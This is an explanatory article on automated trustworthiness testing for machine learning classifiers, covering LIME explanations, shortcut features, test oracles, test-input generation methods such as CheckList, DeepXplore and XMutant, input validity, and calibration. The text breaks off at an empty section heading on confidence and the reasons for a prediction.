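# Automated trustworthiness testing for machine learning classifiers

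## What makes a classifier's prediction trustworthy?

Automated trustworthiness testing is a form of software testing for machine learning classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as an email, a photograph or a piece of code, to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary testing measures how often a classifier predicts the right class. Trustworthiness testing examines the reasons behind the correct predictions, because a classifier can reach a right answer from evidence unrelated to the task and may fail when that evidence is missing. People have usually done this by reading an explanation of each prediction, but in 2024 researchers began to publish programs that automate this work.

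A developer builds a classifier by running a training algorithm, which adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels on most of the training examples. The developer keeps other labelled examples out of training and measures accuracy as the share of these held-out examples that the classifier gets right. However, held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so any oddity of the collection turns up in both.

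The standard example is a classifier that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained, in *Why Should I Trust You?*, to tell posts in an internet discussion group on atheism from posts in one on Christianity. The posts come from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of around 18,000 posts on 20 topics. The classifier was right on 94% of the held-out posts, but one of its predictions was driven by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern. According to *LIME*, an introductory blog post from 2016, the word appeared in almost 20% of them and only twice under Christianity.

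Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. It predicts the class in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. To measure the effect of the shortcuts, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the classifier on 819 new webpages for each of the two subjects. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the misleading features, scored higher on the webpages (69.0%) but lower on held-out posts (88.6%), so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the version that generalized worse.

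Headers do not explain the whole fall, since webpages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways and the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, part of the documentation for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, provides a more controlled comparison. A simple classifier for four of the topics had an F-score of 0.88, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Removing only the headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test posts lowered the score to 0.77. Retraining on stripped posts did not bring it back up.

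### Trustworthiness and trust

The testing literature takes its definition of trustworthiness from Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. A system is trustworthy to a stakeholder in a given context if and only if:

- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the stakeholder would be justified in believing (a), if they came to believe it.

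Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague. They argue that a hiring system must be fair to work properly, even if nobody wrote fairness into its requirements. Condition (b) makes trustworthiness relative to a person. A new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into how it works. The word "would" means that nobody has to hold the belief yet, so a system can be trustworthy before anyone has heard of it. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) shortens the condition to the stakeholder having a justified belief, which leaves out this case.

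Trust, unlike trustworthiness, is an attitude that a person holds towards a system. A judge may put great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver may distrust a very reliable navigation system. Designers have much more control over trustworthiness than over trust, which also depends on marketing, past experience and the opinions of friends. Explanations do not reliably increase trust either. Kästner and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it, and they point out that an explanation that exposes a fault may well lower trust.

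Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled snowy pictures "wolf" whatever the animal. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first. Only three did after seeing the same predictions with the parts of each image the classifier had relied on, and the number who named snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

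For trustworthiness testing, a trustworthy classifier is one that is "right for the right reasons", as Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) put it in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*. Other evaluations, described in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025), compare a system's outputs with the behaviour expected of it. The newsgroup classifier would do well by that standard on posts from the archive, where its outputs were nearly all correct. Much of the machine learning literature uses "trustworthiness" more broadly, and Cho and colleagues list robustness, security, transparency, fairness and safety as its usual components before setting that usage aside. A classifier can be right for the right reasons and still treat groups unfairly, leak private data or be vulnerable to attack.

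### How LIME explains a prediction

A tester needs an account of the reasons for a prediction before judging them. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained theirs with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which they introduced in the same paper. LIME makes altered copies of one input, collects the classifier's output for each, and works out which parts of the input affected the output. It does not need access to the classifier's internals.

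For text, LIME makes each altered copy by removing words. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) describes how LIME chooses them. If the text has *d* distinct words, LIME picks a number *s* between 1 and *d*, each equally likely, and then picks *s* of the words at random. It removes every occurrence of those words, so if "good" appears ten times and is picked, all ten are removed. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) gives the number of altered copies as 1,000, while Cho and colleagues used 5,000.

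Many of these copies have lost half their words or more and no longer resemble the original. LIME therefore gives each copy *z* a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original text *x*:

weight(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then fits a simple linear model *g* to the classifier *f* by minimizing the sum of weight(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the copies. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that the default implementation uses weighted ridge regression, which also pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero. Each word's coefficient in *g* is its importance score, and the list of words with their scores is the explanation.

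The example below uses a short sentence from the LIME blog post, "I hate this movie". The probabilities are invented. The weights follow from the formula with σ = 0.25 and *D* as the cosine distance between lists of ones and zeros that mark which words are present.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| I hate this movie | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| hate this movie | 0.90 | 0.75 |
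| I this movie | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| I hate movie | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| I hate | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Taking out "hate" lowers the probability by 0.60. Taking out "I" or "this" changes nothing, and losing "movie" as well as "this" costs 0.10. Leaving aside the small pull towards zero, one linear model fits all six rows exactly:

probability = 0.20 + 0.60 × hate + 0.10 × movie + 0 × I + 0 × this

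Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation is then 0.60 for "hate", 0.10 for "movie", and zero for the other words. A linear model rarely fits a real classifier this exactly, and the weights matter when it doesn't. If the classifier had returned 0.50 for "I" alone, no linear model could have matched every row, but an error on that row would have counted about one fortieth as much as the same error on a sentence with one word missing.

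Suppose a second classifier also gives the full sentence a probability of 0.90, but its scores are 0.60 for "movie" and 0.10 for "hate". Perhaps most of the reviews containing "movie" in its training data were negative. Both classifiers are right about this sentence, with the same confidence, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy. But the second would probably misclassify "I love this movie".

LIME's scores can also predict how the classifier's output will change if words are removed, which anyone can check by removing them. In the blog post, a classifier gave one newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the classifier's actual output was close to that.

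### Faithfulness and plausibility

A person or program may judge an explanation by its faithfulness or its plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. An explanation can have one without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce fluent reasons for any prediction, but the classifier may not have used them. The explanation of the newsgroup classifier is faithful but implausible, since no informed person would sort religious from atheist writing by the word "Posting".

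Trustworthiness tests depend on both the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation but measure only plausibility. Cho and colleagues use plausibility as a proxy for trustworthiness and assume that the explanation is faithful. If it is, an implausible explanation is evidence that the classifier used a shortcut. Otherwise, the test may raise a false alarm about a sound prediction or, more dangerously, miss a shortcut because the explanation looks plausible.

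Some evidence supports the assumption. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two simple kinds of classifier to use at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features each prediction could use. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of these features. Large neural networks come with no such list, so researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says that the conclusions from these measures vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is an open problem. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions in passing a defect specific to LIME, which is that repeated runs on the same input can give different results.

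Some researchers object to plausibility as a goal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as something an explainer pursues in order to persuade, and calls its pursuit in AI explanations an ethical issue. The objection is strongest against explanation methods that developers tune to please readers. LIME's fitting procedure only matches the classifier's outputs using a limited number of words, with no term for human approval, so it can show the reader an implausible list. If a developer chose among explanation methods by how sensible their output looked, a plausibility test on that output would lose most of its value.

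### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle decides whether a test's outcome is acceptable. A simple oracle for accuracy compares the predicted class with the label. Ordinary labels don't include the right reasons for each example, so there is no ready-made oracle for testing the reasons behind a prediction. Tung and colleagues call this the trustworthiness oracle problem.

People can evidently judge a classifier by the explanations for its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers who had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. They showed the workers explanations from the original and cleaned newsgroup classifiers side by side, for six documents with at most six words highlighted in each. Most workers picked the classifier that did better on webpages. In another experiment, workers marked words that the original classifier ought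 not to use. Three rounds of marking, at 3.6 minutes a round, produced classifiers that did much better on the webpages. But the volume of work is a problem, because a test set may hold thousands of predictions and people have to review them again for each new version of a classifier.

Cho and colleagues use "trustworthiness oracle" to mean a function that takes a prediction and its explanation and returns true if the explanation is plausible and false otherwise. Tung and colleagues build on a definition of a trustworthy prediction as one that is correct and rests on plausible reasoning. For text, they count the reasoning as plausible if the words that contributed most to the prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class. Cho and colleagues' program, TOWER, judges plausibility by comparing the words in the explanation directly with the name of the class, while Tung and colleagues'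 program, TOKI, first assembles a list of keywords for the class.

Any prediction by a text classifier then falls into one of three cases:

1. The predicted class is wrong.
2. The predicted class is right, and the words behind it are relevant to the class.
3. The predicted class is right, and the words behind it are irrelevant.

Accuracy does not distinguish between the last two, so the oracle is designed to do so. It does not test wrong predictions. These already fail Kästner's definition because the system did not work properly, and the label is enough to identify them. Tung and colleagues add that when a prediction is wrong, finding out why matters more than rating its reasons, although the explanation may also help find the cause.

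Requiring a trustworthy prediction to be correct affects how to read the results. Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 inputs right and an oracle approves the reasons for 700 of those 940. Trustworthy predictions then make up 74% of the correct ones and 70% of all inputs, so a report that omits the denominator is ambiguous. The requirement also means that the test needs labelled data. Tung and colleagues suggest that oracles could monitor a classifier in live use, but live inputs arrive without labels, so an oracle could check only the reasons for a prediction and not whether it is correct.

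Actual explanations often mix relevant and irrelevant words, so every oracle needs a rule for the mixture. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, removed them from each input, and labelled the prediction untrustworthy if it changed. Under that rule, the prediction for a post full of theology would pass even if an untrustworthy header had contributed heavily, as long as the theology was enough to produce the same prediction without it. An oracle based only on the explanation might reject that prediction. The first rule tests whether the classifier needed the untrustworthy features, while the second considers how much they contributed, and there is no settled view on which a tester should prefer.

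### Trustworthiness compared with robustness

A prediction is locally robust if it stays the same under changes to the input that would not alter a person's judgement, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Tung and colleagues argue that robustness and trustworthiness overlap but are not the same, and they illustrate this mainly with a single Amazon review.

A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT correctly labelled the review negative, with high confidence. LIME ranked "back", "the", "anything" and "through" among the most important words, though none of them relates to a bad opinion. The researchers first tried to overturn the prediction with TextAttack, a toolkit that generates altered texts meant to fool a classifier. They also replaced ten of the highlighted words by hand, for example changing "anything" to "whatsoever" and "through" to "by". The label stayed negative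 every time, so a tester who looked only at these changes would have called the prediction robust.

When the researchers then removed some of the irrelevant words instead of replacing them, the classifier labelled the review positive, even though it still contained phrases such as "too slow" and "give up". The researchers also inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the label changed to negative.

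One review can show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The ten replaced words also included "slow" and "not", so this classifier did not rely on irrelevant words alone. The contrast with robustness is also less sharp than it appears. Removing or inserting a few empty words doesn't change a person's judgement of the review, so both failures count as robustness failures under the general definition. The example supports a narrower claim, that robustness tests built on synonyms can miss a shortcut. It also suggests a practical use for explanations, because the researchers had a list of suspect words and did not have to search blindly for a change that would break the prediction.

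A prediction can also be trustworthy without being robust. A classifier may label a review negative because it contains the word "dreadful", which is a good reason, and still mislabel a similar review that uses a rarer word with the same meaning.

### From one prediction to a whole model

All these verdicts concern single predictions, whereas Kästner's definition concerns a system in a context. Tung and colleagues call the trustworthiness of a single prediction local trustworthiness. Global trustworthiness is the ability to make trustworthy predictions across a broad range of inputs, and they warn that a model may lack it even if most of its predictions observed so far were trustworthy. They restrict their method to local trustworthiness.

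Cho and colleagues also propose averaging the verdicts over many test cases to measure the model's overall trustworthiness. Ribeiro and colleagues relied on human readers, who have time for only a few explanations. They therefore designed an algorithm that picks a small set of predictions whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible, so that readers do not keep seeing the same few words. A program can process every explanation, but the average still depends on the inputs. If all of them come from the newsgroup archive, the average gives no information about webpages, where the classifier with 94% held-out accuracy was right 57.3% of the time.

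## Where do the test inputs come from?

Test inputs can be held-out examples, which come with labels to check the predictions against. Testers can also select inputs from unlabelled data, write them, alter existing ones or generate new ones with a program, but they then need another source for the expected result. Researchers designed most of these techniques to find wrong predictions. A trustworthiness test examines correct predictions, so it has to use the same inputs differently.

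### Selecting from existing data

Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, but people to check the answers are not. Only the owner of an inbox can say whether a program filed an email in the right folder, and the owner won't check hundreds of them. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, compared three ways of choosing the few messages that such a user should check:

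- **Confidence:** start with the messages for which the classifier gave its answer the lowest probability.
- **Distance:** start with the messages that are, on average, least similar to the training examples.
- **Relevance:** start with the messages that contain the fewest of the 20 most informative words.

All three found more failures than random choice. In one experiment, a news classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of stories, but 63% of the stories selected for low confidence were failures. Picking the most typical examples of each class, as an unaided user might, was usually no better than picking at random.

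The researchers then gave 48 people without a computer science background ten minutes to find mistakes among 200 newsgroup messages, about 30 of which had the wrong topic. They found 12.2 mistakes on average with the confidence ranking, compared with 6.5 without any ranking. But the confidence ranking misses mistakes the classifier makes confidently. One short message asked for information about the "Mission Aviation Fellowship", and the classifier confidently filed it under computers instead of religion. Only 9 of the 24 people using the confidence ranking noticed, compared with 19 of the 23 using the relevance ranking, which put the message near the top because it contained no informative words.

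These rankings are better for finding errors than for finding shortcuts. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" was usually right about posts with that word in the header, and such posts closely resembled its training examples. All three rankings would probably place these posts near the bottom, although their explanations are the ones a tester most needs to see.

### Writing tests from templates

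A tester can also write inputs for a specific purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language classifiers. CheckList starts from a list of capabilities a classifier should have, such as handling negation, names or changes over time. For each one, the tester writes simple sentences with known answers.

Templates turn one such sentence into many. For negation in reviews, a template might be "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". If the negations are "didn't" and "can't say I", the verbs are "love" and "like", and the things are "food", "flight" and "service", the tool combines them into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. All 12 are negative, so whoever writes the template can label them in advance. The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment classifier got 76.4% of the sentences from a template like this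 wrong.

Simple tests can reveal that a model scores well without relying on the capability being tested. A version of BERT trained on film reviews correctly classified 91.5% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation, but failed on 84.8% of template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The change of subject from films to flights does not explain this, because RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, failed on only 7.2%. BERT probably classified many of the negated film review sentences correctly by relying on other words.

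To measure how well the method works, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a classifier for two hours. People without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs on average. Those who received the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had the template tools found 6.2. Templates raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198, but most of the increase in bugs found came from having the list of what to test.

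Language models can supply part of the text. In CheckList, the tester blanks out a word, as in "I really {mask} the flight", and RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists, so a person still decides the labels. In another test, for a classifier that detects duplicate questions, RoBERTa rewrote most of a question while keeping its first word and the names in it. The result was labeled as not a duplicate of the original. But RoBERTa could produce a paraphrase by accident, and a classifier that correctly identified it as a duplicate would then fail the test.

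### Relations between inputs

A tester who does not know the right answer for an input may still know how a change to the input should affect the answer. A rule that describes this effect is called a metamorphic relation. CheckList has two types. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the prediction, and a directional test changes the input in a way that should either move the prediction in a particular direction or leave it the same.

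A tester can take an unlabelled tweet addressed to an airline and replace "Cuba" with "Canada", which should not change the sentiment. Google's classifier failed this test on 20.8% of tweets, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%. A prediction counted as a failure if the predicted class changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. In a directional test, the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, which should not make the sentiment more positive. The score from Google's classifier rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

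A relation is valid only if the assumption behind it holds. A test might assume that replacing one city name with another leaves the correct answer unchanged. But if a passenger writes, "We were meant to land in Denver and we're in Boise," replacing "Boise" with "Denver" removes the complaint, and a classifier is right to change its answer. Other relations hold by logic, such as that a classifier deciding whether two questions are duplicates should give the same answer in either order. BERT changed its prediction for 4.4% of pairs when Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues swapped the order of the questions.

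### Disagreement between models

Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that do the same job. If their answers differ and only one can be right, at least one program is wrong, so testers can detect an error without labeling the input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) brought this technique to neural networks and added a way to create inputs that cause disagreement.

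DeepXplore begins with an unlabelled input *x* to which all the networks assign the same class *c*. It picks one network *j* at random and changes *x* in small steps so as to increase

Σ F_k(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ F_j(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ f_n(*x*)

Here F_k(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, and the sum covers every network except *j*. The first two terms keep the other networks on their original answer while pushing network *j* away from it. The last term, the output of a neuron *n* that no test has yet activated, makes the inputs more varied. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Since neural networks are differentiable, DeepXplore can calculate which small change to *x* raises the total fastest.

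Suppose two networks sort pictures into cars and faces, and both give a photograph of a red car a probability of 0.90 for "car". Leaving aside the last term and setting λ₁ to 1, the total is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. After some steps, the probabilities might be 0.85 and 0.40, for a total of 0.45. The second network now answers "face", so the search stops and saves the picture. (The probabilities are invented.)

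DeepXplore limits how it changes inputs, because unrestricted changes would soon produce nonsense. It can brighten or darken a whole photograph, cover one rectangle of it, or add small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions, but it can't delete entries or change the code, so the app still works. Across 15 networks and five datasets, it took about a second on a laptop to find each disagreement. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left for a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

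### Searching for failures

Fuzzing means repeatedly altering inputs until the program under test fails. Some tools change individual pixels, but the results often look like camera faults. Others alter a simpler description of the input. DeepJanus, for instance, represents a handwritten digit as curves defined by control points. It moves a randomly chosen point in a random direction, redraws the digit and runs the classifier on it. If the original was a "3" and the classifier labels the redrawn digit "8", DeepJanus reports a failure.

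Random changes waste effort on parts of the input that the classifier ignores. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, used explanations to direct the changes. Their program repeats these steps until the classifier fails or the budget runs out:

1. Run the classifier on the input and stop if the prediction is wrong.
2. Compute an explanation of the prediction.
3. Pick one part of the input at random, with a higher chance for parts that have higher importance scores.
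4. Change that part, using the explanation to choose the direction where possible.
5. Turn the result back into an ordinary input and return to step 1.

In a film review, the parts are words. XMutant either replaces a word with a synonym or adds a synonym after it, as in "promptly and quickly". If the explanation shows which class each word supports, XMutant adds synonyms only after words that count against the current prediction. In a positive review, this makes the few negative words more prominent, so the classifier is more likely to mislabel it.

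For a digit, the explanation is a heatmap that gives every pixel an importance score. XMutant assigns each pixel to a nearby control point and scores each point by adding up its pixels' importance, with closer pixels counting more. It then chooses a point and moves that point towards the centre of the important pixels around it.

The table below gives the share of about 2,000 correctly classified digits that each method turned into failures. XMutant's heatmaps here come from Grad-CAM++, which uses the network's last image-processing layer.

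| Rounds of changes | XMutant, moving towards important pixels | XMutant, moving in a random direction | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74% | 21% | 15% |
| 500 | 97% | 54% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 77% | 70% |

The version of XMutant that uses the heatmap only to choose which point to move had a small advantage over DeepJanus. Most of the gain came from the version that also uses the heatmap to choose the direction. XMutant's advantage shrinks as the budget grows, and the paper's headline figure of 125% more failures on digits is for 500 rounds.

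After 50 rounds, XMutant had turned 64% of the reviews into failures using an explanation method called Integrated Gradients, compared with 21% for DeepJanus. With LIME, another explanation method, XMutant reached 60%, but Chen and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for generating tests because it has to run the classifier many times for each explanation.

These results are indirect evidence that the explanations were faithful, since changing the highlighted parts altered the predictions faster than random changes did. However, the rates count every changed prediction as a failure, even when the input's correct class had also changed.

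### Generating new images

Methods that alter an existing input produce test inputs fairly close to the original. A generative model, which has learned to produce images like those in its training data, can produce inputs that differ more from the original. It builds each image from a latent vector, a list of numbers that determines features such as shape, colour and pose, and a small change to these numbers can change the whole image.

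Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search with three kinds of generative model, including the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step under the guidance of a written prompt. The search begins with a latent vector whose image the classifier gets right. It makes 25 slightly different copies, generates an image from each and scores the images by

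fitness = probability of the expected class − highest probability of any other class

Suppose a classifier gives an image of a "9" a probability of 0.80 for "9" and 0.15 for "4". The fitness is the difference, 0.65. The search keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness, combines and alters them to refill the group, and repeats this up to 250 times. If there is no improvement, it makes larger changes. Once an image scores 0.45 for "9" and 0.50 for "4", the fitness is −0.05 and the search reports a classifier failure.

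### When a reported failure is false

That last image may really look like a "4", in which case the classifier is right and the test is wrong, or it may not look like a digit at all. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the available labels. Ordinary programs can reject bad inputs, but an animal classifier will label even a photograph of a car as an animal. The original label may also no longer be correct for a valid input, so a reported failure is genuine only if the input is valid and its original label still applies.

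Riccio and Tonella collected failures from five generators, including DeepXplore and DeepJanus, and had two people judge each image. The worst results came from photographs of house numbers, where on average only 38% of the valid images kept their label. People judged 90% of the house-number images from Sinvad, a generator that alters latent vectors, to be valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit, and in one case a "5" had become a convincing "1".

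They also tested two programs that check validity automatically. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, and rejects images that the network rebuilds badly. The programs' results matched people's judgments 78% of the time. They wrongly rejected many readable digits because the background was not completely black, and wrongly accepted collages of ordinary textures that people could not identify as any object. Even a perfect check of this kind would not detect that a "5" had turned into a "1", because both are normal digits.

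More powerful generators have not removed the problem. Maryam and colleagues also had two people judge each failure. The table below shows their counts for the diffusion model when the search started with larger changes. An image counts as valid only if both people judged it valid. This rule is stricter than the one used in 2022, when the researchers left out images on which the two people disagreed.

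| Images | Reported failures | Valid | Valid with original label | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Small photos of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

For house numbers, 19 in 20 reported failures were not genuine, even though the same generator worked well for pizzas. A generative adversarial network, an older and much faster type of model, did better on handwritten digits, where 42 of 96 failures were genuine. A newer generator is therefore not necessarily a better source of tests, and the validity rate for one kind of image is a poor guide to the rate for another.

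XMutant's results need the same correction. Ten people judged about 90% of its misclassified digits to be valid, but only about 70% to have kept the intended label, so roughly 30% of the reported failures were doubtful. DeepJanus had lower rates, and they fell as the number of rounds grew. For reviews, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified at least 89% of the altered texts as valid and gave at least 75% the original label. Some of the other labels may reflect real changes of meaning, since adding a synonym to every negative word may make a review negative, and some may be GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

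Studies from 2026 report improvements, though not always in validity. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a method that adapts an extra network for each test to steer a diffusion model towards an image that causes a chosen failure. The method found 20–100% more relevant failures than existing methods, and people rated its images up to 90% more realistic. Realism is not the same as validity, though. A heavily edited photograph of a dog may look unreal and still clearly show a dog, and a realistic "1" is no use as a test of "5". The relative improvements also don't show how many of the images were usable.

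Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to prevent invalid images by truncation, which keeps latent vectors away from the extremes where generators tend to produce strange images. They found that mixing latent vectors, using a binary search to find the right mixture, detected more faults than random truncation and produced more valid and more varied images.

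Human judges are expensive, so many studies measure how far each generated input has moved from its original. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists similarity of meaning and average distance between pixels among these measures. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares images using a separate vision model and calls the distance "semantic drift". Such measures can flag inputs that have changed a lot, but a small distance does not guarantee that the label is still correct, because a few strokes can turn one digit into another.

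### Tests that bring their own oracle

Search tools and image generators give each new input the label of the input they started from, so they fail when the correct label changes. Metamorphic relations and differential testing don't need a label, because the rule or the other models act as the oracle. That makes them attractive for automated testing, but both compare outputs with other outputs, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut can still pass.

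A tester might require that the newsgroup classifier predict the same topic when the place names in the body of a post are changed. The classifier would pass because its prediction relies on the word "Posting" in the header, which the test doesn't change. A classifier that ignored the body completely would pass every test of this kind, and would look more stable than one that used the body. Deleting the header would expose the problem, but the tester would first have to suspect that headers matter.

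Agreement between models has a similar weakness. Three classifiers trained on the same archive would probably all learn that "Posting" indicates atheism, so they would agree because of the same irrelevant word. Differential testing works better if the models have different weaknesses. The original newsgroup classifier and the version trained after people had removed misleading words would be a useful pair, since they should disagree about a Christian post whose header contains words like "Posting".

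Even XMutant, which computes an explanation at every step, does not check whether the explanation makes sense. If "back" has the highest importance score in a negative review, XMutant treats it as a promising word to alter, whether or not it has anything to do with a bad opinion. If the prediction stays the same after all the changes, XMutant reports no failure.

A tester can still use these methods to supply inputs for a trustworthiness test by keeping the inputs that the classifier classifies correctly and giving their explanations to a trustworthiness oracle. Validity then matters for the inputs that pass as well as those that fail. If a generator turns a "5" into a "1" and the classifier still answers "5", the label carried over from the original input marks the prediction as correct, and the oracle judges the reasons for a wrong answer.

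## Does a classifier's confidence show which predictions to trust?

Explanations take time to compute, and LIME may run the classifier thousands of times to produce one. Most classifiers already return a confidence value with each prediction, which requires no extra computation. If low confidence reliably identified predictions made for bad reasons, testers could use it instead of explanations.

### Confidence and calibration

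A neural network first computes a raw score *z* for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, scores of 3 for "atheism" and 1 for "Christianity" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Nothing in this formula guarantees that such predictions are right 88% of the time. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of its decisions at 80% confidence are correct, to take the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

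ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. It recommends a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2, for example, turns the scores 3 and 1 into 1.5 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Temperature scaling also leaves the reasons for the prediction unchanged.

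Some products also use "confidence" for a different quantity. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In one example, a model gave an emergency patient a probability of 0.896 for "immediate", 0.061 for "urgent" and 0.043 for "non-urgent", but reported a confidence of 0.632. That number is a measure of how concentrated the three probabilities are, not an estimate of accuracy.

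A perfectly calibrated classifier can still rely on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts only by whether the header contains "Posting". The table shows invented results for 1,000 held-out posts.

| Posts | Number | Prediction | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "Posting" | 200 | Atheism | 0.99 | 198 (99%) |
| Without "Posting" | 800 | Christianity | 0.60 | 480 (60%) |

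Confidence equals accuracy in both rows, so the calibration error is zero, even though the classifier ignores everything the posts say about religion. If someone strips the headers, it labels all 1,000 posts "Christianity" with a confidence of 0.60 and gets only 482 right. Calibration therefore depends on the data used to measure it, and a shortcut that works throughout that data does not affect it. In chest X-rays, a chest drain can act as a shortcut, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026). A classifier that recognised the drain instead of the disease could still give accurate probabilities in a hospital where the two usually occur together.

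Testers can learn more from calibration by measuring it on data where a known shortcut fails. Delaunay did so with sentence pairs that mislead models relying on cues such as shared words. The new models with at least 4 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.030–0.087, compared with 0.144 or 0.378 for a conventional language model, depending on how it gave its answers. But such a test covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of.

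Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, examined whether real classifiers can be well calibrated and still rely on shortcuts, using five language models and eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if one of its three most important words was also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted class. On news topics, 92–97% of predictions were based on shortcuts by this definition, yet the calibration error was only 0.01 for every model.

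The researchers conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the results for individual tasks are mixed. Of the five models, BERT had the highest share of shortcut predictions in both judging grammar and sorting questions, yet its calibration error was the lowest for grammar (0.11) and the highest for questions (0.39). The study's definition of a shortcut also includes words that are good evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The study is better evidence that a model can have low calibration error while relying heavily on a few typical words than that the two tend to occur together.

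### Confidence and the reasons for a prediction

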